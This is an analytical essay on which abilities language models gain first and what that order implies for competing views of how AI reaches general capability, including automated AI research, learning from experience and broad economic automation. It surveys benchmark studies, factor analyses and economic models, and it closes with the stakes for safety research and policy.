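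A better test would keep the kind of judgement the same and vary only how soon the answer is known. Researchers could train a model to predict which of two experiments will give the better result, using some experiments that take a day and others that take six months. If the model predicted the short experiments much better after training on the same number of each, slow feedback would be an obstacle in itself. If it predicted both equally well, the main problem would be the shortage of examples, because a company that runs thousands of short experiments completes only a few long ones. Wen and colleagues' results already suggest that a model can learn from recorded outcomes.

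The lag may be shrinking, since METR's staff rate newer models higher at designing evaluations than models from a year ago. But these ratings cover only one kind of task, and METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. Progress in judgement may therefore go unnoticed for longer than progress in coding did.

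## What the order of capabilities says about paths to general capability

Language models became good at engineering before they showed much research judgement, and people disagree about how they will reach general capability from there. Some expect models to take over AI research and gain their remaining abilities that way. Others think models need a different kind of training, or that AI will spread through ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers. Each view depends on assumptions about which abilities come early, so evidence about the order can count for or against it.

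### Taking over AI research first

On the best-known route, language models automate AI research, and the research then supplies whatever they lack. The argument has three premises:

1. Models gain the skills for AI research before they are generally capable.
2. Those skills are enough to make AI progress much faster.
3. Faster research reaches the missing abilities.

The claim that language models acquire research skills early is most plausible if research is mostly programming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists the beliefs that make automated research seem close. Among them are that AI researchers spend much of their time optimising software, testing ways to train models and building interfaces, and that much of this work is software engineering.

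Tests of whole research projects are less encouraging. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The technique comes from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and the best one achieved 15 percent of the technique's gain. This is an early result based on a single technique, and an easier one might have given a better score.

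Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the team concluded in its summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they could not yet do open-ended research. So models have gained the engineering skills early, but not yet all the skills that AI research requires. In companies that use AI to build AI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026).

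Engineering alone might still speed up progress a lot. AI as Normal Technology replies that if many bottlenecks remain, Amdahl's law will keep the overall gain small. If AI can do half of the work, doing that half ten times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast raises that only to about 2. Mowshowitz points out that METR, which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. But such a bottleneck is hard to see in advance. In the example, research gets steadily faster at first, and the limit becomes clear only once AI's half takes almost no time.

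Whether faster research would produce the missing abilities depends on which abilities are missing. A program can check whether a model has read a picture correctly, so more experiments should help researchers improve that skill. It is less obvious how more experiments would improve research judgement, because a company that can't tell good judgement from bad can't tell which experiment improved it. People who expect faster research to succeed can answer that researchers don't need to know the solution in advance. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was also once an idea that nobody had tried at scale, and more research makes another such discovery more likely. This is reasonable, but it relies on a future discovery, and we can't predict whether that will happen from the order in which models acquired their skills.

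### Easy questions that models still get wrong

To say that research skills came before general capability, we need to know what models still fail at. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four closely related versions to see whether a model that solved one would also solve the others.

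The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across the versions in a family, the average fell to about 86 percent. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

The lower score is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time, so a strict enough scoring rule can turn rare errors into a large shortfall. People make mistakes too, and we would have to score them by the same rule before calling 86 percent subhuman. The questions are also harder for models than an ordinary set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only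 if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

This result narrows the before-generality reading. In the spring of 2026, when the researchers were collecting these failures, Claude could already speed up training code far more than a skilled person could in a day. Engineering skill therefore came before reliable perception, as the reading predicts. But the gap on easy questions is now a few percentage points on a single try, so if general capability required only competence at such questions, the best models would be close to it. If they are that close and still lack research judgement, then judgement may come after general capability, contrary to the reading.

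Much depends on what the definition includes. The exam consists of single questions, with no long projects and nothing that requires a body. Even within vision, the exam may understate what models lack. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that require an intuitive sense of the scene, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf that has gaps. They would, but three leading models answered no on all three attempts. Elorian, an AI company, presumably picked striking examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

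### How far abilities rise together

If research skills could race ahead while everything else stood still, we would expect models that are good at coding to be no better than others at unrelated tests. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In its simplest form, the score of model i on test j is

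xᵢⱼ = aⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where gᵢ is the model's general ability, aⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. If one g accounts for most of the differences between models, abilities largely rise together.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, fitted several factors to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were academic tests, and four stood in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the largest factor accounted for about 75 percent of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

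Models can be much better at some skills than others even when one factor explains most of the variation in their scores. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 10, 20 and 30 on reading pictures. The scores are perfectly correlated, but coding is far ahead throughout. Factor analysis can therefore provide evidence against the idea that coding advances alone, but it can't rule out that coding develops early.

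Some of the correlation comes from release dates. Newer models have more compute, better data and better training, so they tend to do better on every test. If the release date explained half of the variation in each of two scores and the rest was unrelated, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.5. Zhu found that the date explained about half of the variation in the largest factor. Removing the effect of the date from every benchmark cut the factor's share from 75 to 60 percent, but given the uncertainty, the true drop could be zero. The improvement from year to year is real, but it may come from developers working on many abilities at once rather than from one underlying ability.

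The four benchmarks of professional work didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance, which is some evidence against a sharp split between academic and practical skill. But when he predicted the scores on each of these benchmarks from the other eleven, three factors explained slightly more of the variation than an overall average did (81 percent versus 77). This advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. One general score therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably misses a little.

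It would miss more if the benchmarks tested a wider range of abilities. Zhu left the only benchmark with pictures out of his main analysis because too few models had a score on it, so the analysis doesn't measure visual understanding, the weakness that caused most of the errors in *Humanity’s First Exam*. The number of factors also depends on the tests and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

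Some evidence suggests that abilities have become less correlated across models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from different periods on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The main component of the scores accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64 percent after September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. This is what we would expect if reinforcement learning improves some skills much more than others. However, the later period contains only four models, so the main component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. The older tests were also nearly saturated by then, so the remaining differences in their scores were mostly noise. Krakauer calls the results preliminary.

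Models can also share weaknesses. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail at matching human judgements on the same experiments. A weakness shared by two companies' models is more likely to come from how both companies train than from an oversight at one of them, so it becomes more important to ask whether another kind of training would avoid it.

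### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) grant that training on human data has made language models very general, but they expect future agents to reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience". Silver led the work on AlphaZero. Sutton is known for a 2019 essay that, according to The Decoder, argued that the biggest advances have come from general methods that use a lot of computing and little built-in human knowledge.

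TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that the case for learning from experience starts from the claim that progress from human data alone is slowing. Text records what people have worked out, and a model that only imitates it has no obvious way to go further. An agent that acts and sees the results can discover things nobody has written down, and it keeps getting data as long as it acts. AlphaZero is the best example, because its play contains patterns absent from human games.

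The order of learning gives this view some support. Language models rarely corrected their own mistakes during pretraining, when nothing they wrote had consequences, while AlphaZero learned early to judge positions from the results of its games. Language models trained with reinforcement learning also learn from experience, so their progress since 2024 supports Silver and Sutton too. Silver and Sutton differ from current practice mainly in how much of the learning they think should come from experience.

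A critic could accept that experience is necessary but deny that it can supply most of an agent's capability. Where success is rare, an agent without prior knowledge has almost nothing to learn from, and human text is the easiest known source of that knowledge to obtain. An agent can also learn from experience only what its environment reveals. After a year of research, it will know whether its experiments ran, but it may not know whether it chose the right question, a difficulty language models also face. And pretraining is a general method that improves with more computing, so Sutton's essay isn't clearly an argument for experience over text.

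### Breadth from text, depth from practice

Pretraining may give a model shallow competence in nearly every subject, while reinforcement learning may produce deep skill only in the tasks that developers apply it to. If so, the two together can produce a generally capable system, provided that people or AI systems can apply reinforcement learning to a wide enough range of tasks.

In the online discussion *Sparks of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI forecasting, thinks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the only method that currently teaches language models a wide variety of deep skills. An agent that keeps notes or rewrites its scaffold doesn't gain such skills that way. It could fill its memory with advice about chess and still play badly. He therefore thinks the nearest path to real self-improvement is for models to automate the routine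 work of AI research, including setting up reinforcement learning for new skills.

A rough calculation shows why automation matters here. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for practice and pays $10 for every million tokens its model writes. It can then afford 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If a task takes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, this is enough for

3 × 10¹⁴ / (16 × 20,000) ≈ 9 × 10⁸

tasks, or nearly a billion. People can't write a billion different tasks with reliable checks. If models could, the company could train far more skills, and the choice of skills would depend less on what its staff had time to set up.

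Of the views that concern training, this one fits the recorded order best. It explains why models knew a little about almost everything before they were very good at anything, and why coding and mathematics then pulled ahead. It also fits the finding that reinforcement learning usually needs some relevant pretraining to build on, though a small amount can be enough. But the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because people formed the view after most of these facts were known. Companies' spending on coding would also have produced much the same pattern.

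The difficulty is checking whether the model has succeeded. A model that can write a new mathematics problem can often write a program to mark the answer, and systems such as Absolute Zero already work this way. To practise a skill like choosing a research direction, the model would need a way to recognise success, and a model without judgement is poorly equipped to write that test. Automated practice could therefore make models very good at many checkable skills without improving the others. With enough varied practice, the skills might still carry over to tasks without checks. Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiments are discouraging, since the skills carried over poorly to problems that needed a new idea, but they used a small model and a narrow set of tasks, so they don't rule this out.

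Nesov considers this path the most plausible explanation if AI were to reach general capability or recursive self-improvement in 2026 or 2027, but he doesn't claim that it is likely to succeed soon. He thinks AI is more likely to get there eventually through breakthroughs that nobody has yet identified or through unexpected effects of scale.

### Choosing what to learn

Another argument is that the amount of experience matters less than who controls it. A researcher develops judgement by choosing questions, designing experiments and dealing with the results, while someone who only carries out other people's projects just gets better at carrying them out. A language model makes no choices during pretraining, because its predictions don't affect which text it sees next. If judgement develops only through making choices, and if pretraining, as the longest stage of training, fixes much of what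 a model can later become, then a model that starts with pretraining may never develop good judgement. To develop it, an agent would have to direct its own learning from the beginning.

A 1960s experiment with kittens gives some support to the first part of this claim. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a chamber, and its movements carried the other in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight. AlphaZero has a similar limit, because training never changed its search procedure.

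However, a kitten learning to control its paws is very different from a scientist learning what is worth studying. Scientists learn this partly by reading about other people's successes and failures, and language models can evidently do the same. Wen and colleagues' system beat human experts at comparing research ideas, though it had never chosen an experiment. The newer models that did better at designing evaluations for METR also started with ordinary pretraining.

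The claim that pretraining does permanent damage is the weakest part of the argument. The argument predicts that judgement will be the last research skill to appear, and it is, but slow feedback would delay it just as much. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train two models with the same compute. One would choose its own texts and exercises from an early stage, and the other would be given the same selection. Both would then receive the same reinforcement learning and try to predict the results of new experiments. If the model that chose its material did much better, making the choices would matter in itself. If both did equally well, developers could teach judgement by supplying the right material.

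### Ordinary jobs before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that it is a mistake to focus on AI research, as all of the arguments above do. They expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, because a researcher's job requires most of the abilities that other jobs require.

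They illustrate this with the US government's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of the tasks, such as writing papers and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could also do many other jobs, so research would be among the last to be automated, and people would notice the change in the labour market long before any explosion in research.

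The example suits Erdil and Barnett's argument better than AI research does. AI researchers handle no tissue samples and do nearly all of their work on a computer. Much of what remains is coordination and long projects, which do support their point. Automation since 2025 hasn't followed the order they expected, because AI took over most of the coding at leading AI companies before it replaced most office workers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI recently tried six models on eleven of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet do the job. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation, and nobody has fully automated AI research either, so their prediction could still come true.

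They also doubt that automated research would speed up AI very much on its own, because researchers need computing for experiments as well as ideas. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour L and compute K matter equally to begin with, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. With L and K both at 1, output is 1. If AI then supplies unlimited labour while compute stays the same, the labour term shrinks to zero and output rises to a limit of about 5. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the one Tadepalli used for Anthropic, and output has no limit. Ten times the labour would give about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55), and a thousand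 times the labour would give about 45 times.

A modest difference in σ can determine whether growth is limited to fivefold or can go on indefinitely, and as the two authors say, nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Manufacturing is a distant comparison, because an AI researcher can sometimes redesign an experiment to need less compute, while a factory worker can't redesign the machine to need less steel.

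They calculate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and they conclude that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work. This argument can be right even if they are wrong about the order in which AI acquires capabilities, because AI could learn to do research first and still create most of its value through other work.

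### What an observed order leaves open

Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from one training method, pretraining on human text followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if models trained this way learn coding before judgement, it doesn't follow that judgement depends on coding, or that a system trained another way would learn them in the same order.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without first watching people play, though it had easier controls than OpenAI's agent, which started from random weights and failed. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have wrongly concluded that every agent must watch people play first. The result showed only that one version of learning without human examples failed at one level of effort.

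AI companies have spent years and vast sums on improving language models, while nobody has given an agent trained from scratch a comparable amount of computing and a world full of programming tasks. That may change, because Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with initial funding reported at around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). If the company made agents that learned mostly from experience and still lacked judgement, that would be stronger evidence about this route than the current absence of such agents.

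The same caution applies to the leading route. A training recipe that has taught a model nine-tenths of the skills on a list may still fail to teach the rest, because those may be the skills it teaches badly. To show that one skill depends on another, researchers have to intervene, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. Nobody has done such an experiment for something as broad as research judgement.

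### Why the sequence still matters

Even an order that holds only for current methods helps people prepare for AI's effects. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that early changes will affect who has power and what tools people have when later changes arrive. It compares three possible sequences. In one, AI has little effect until an explosion in AI research. In another, AI agents first transform the economy, and societies learn to live with them by trial and error. In the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together, which could leave them better able to handle later changes, or more easily misled.

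The right preparations depend on whether an intelligence explosion comes before or after AI changes the economy. If a sudden explosion came first, today's institutions would have to cope more or less as they are, so it would make sense to prepare to automate safety research and to agree in advance on how to slow down. If the economy changed first, governments would face mass redundancies and new concentrations of wealth before superhuman AI, and legal rules for AI agents would be more urgent. Forethought doubts that AI will have little effect before the explosion, because technologies rarely advance in large jumps and today's systems already seem close to being able to cause major changes.

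If AI first speeds up the parts of AI research that are easy to score and consist mostly of engineering, it will probably help researchers make AI more capable before it helps them make AI safe. Researchers can see within hours that a better scaffold raises a benchmark score, but they may need years to judge a theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and companies have less to gain from such a theory. There are exceptions in both kinds of research. New pretraining methods need expensive experiments that faster coding can't replace, while tests for dangerous capabilities involve a lot of engineering and could benefit early. But if most capability research became ten times as fast two years before safety research did, developers could build systems that safety researchers had barely begun to understand.

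As Forethought stresses, people can change this order by putting money and effort into the technologies they want first. A company could let its safety researchers use a new model for a month before anyone else. Researchers could also turn more safety problems into tasks with clear scores, as Anthropic did for supervising strong models with weak ones. But the winning methods in that work didn't transfer cleanly to large models, so a clear score helps only as far as it measures the real problem.
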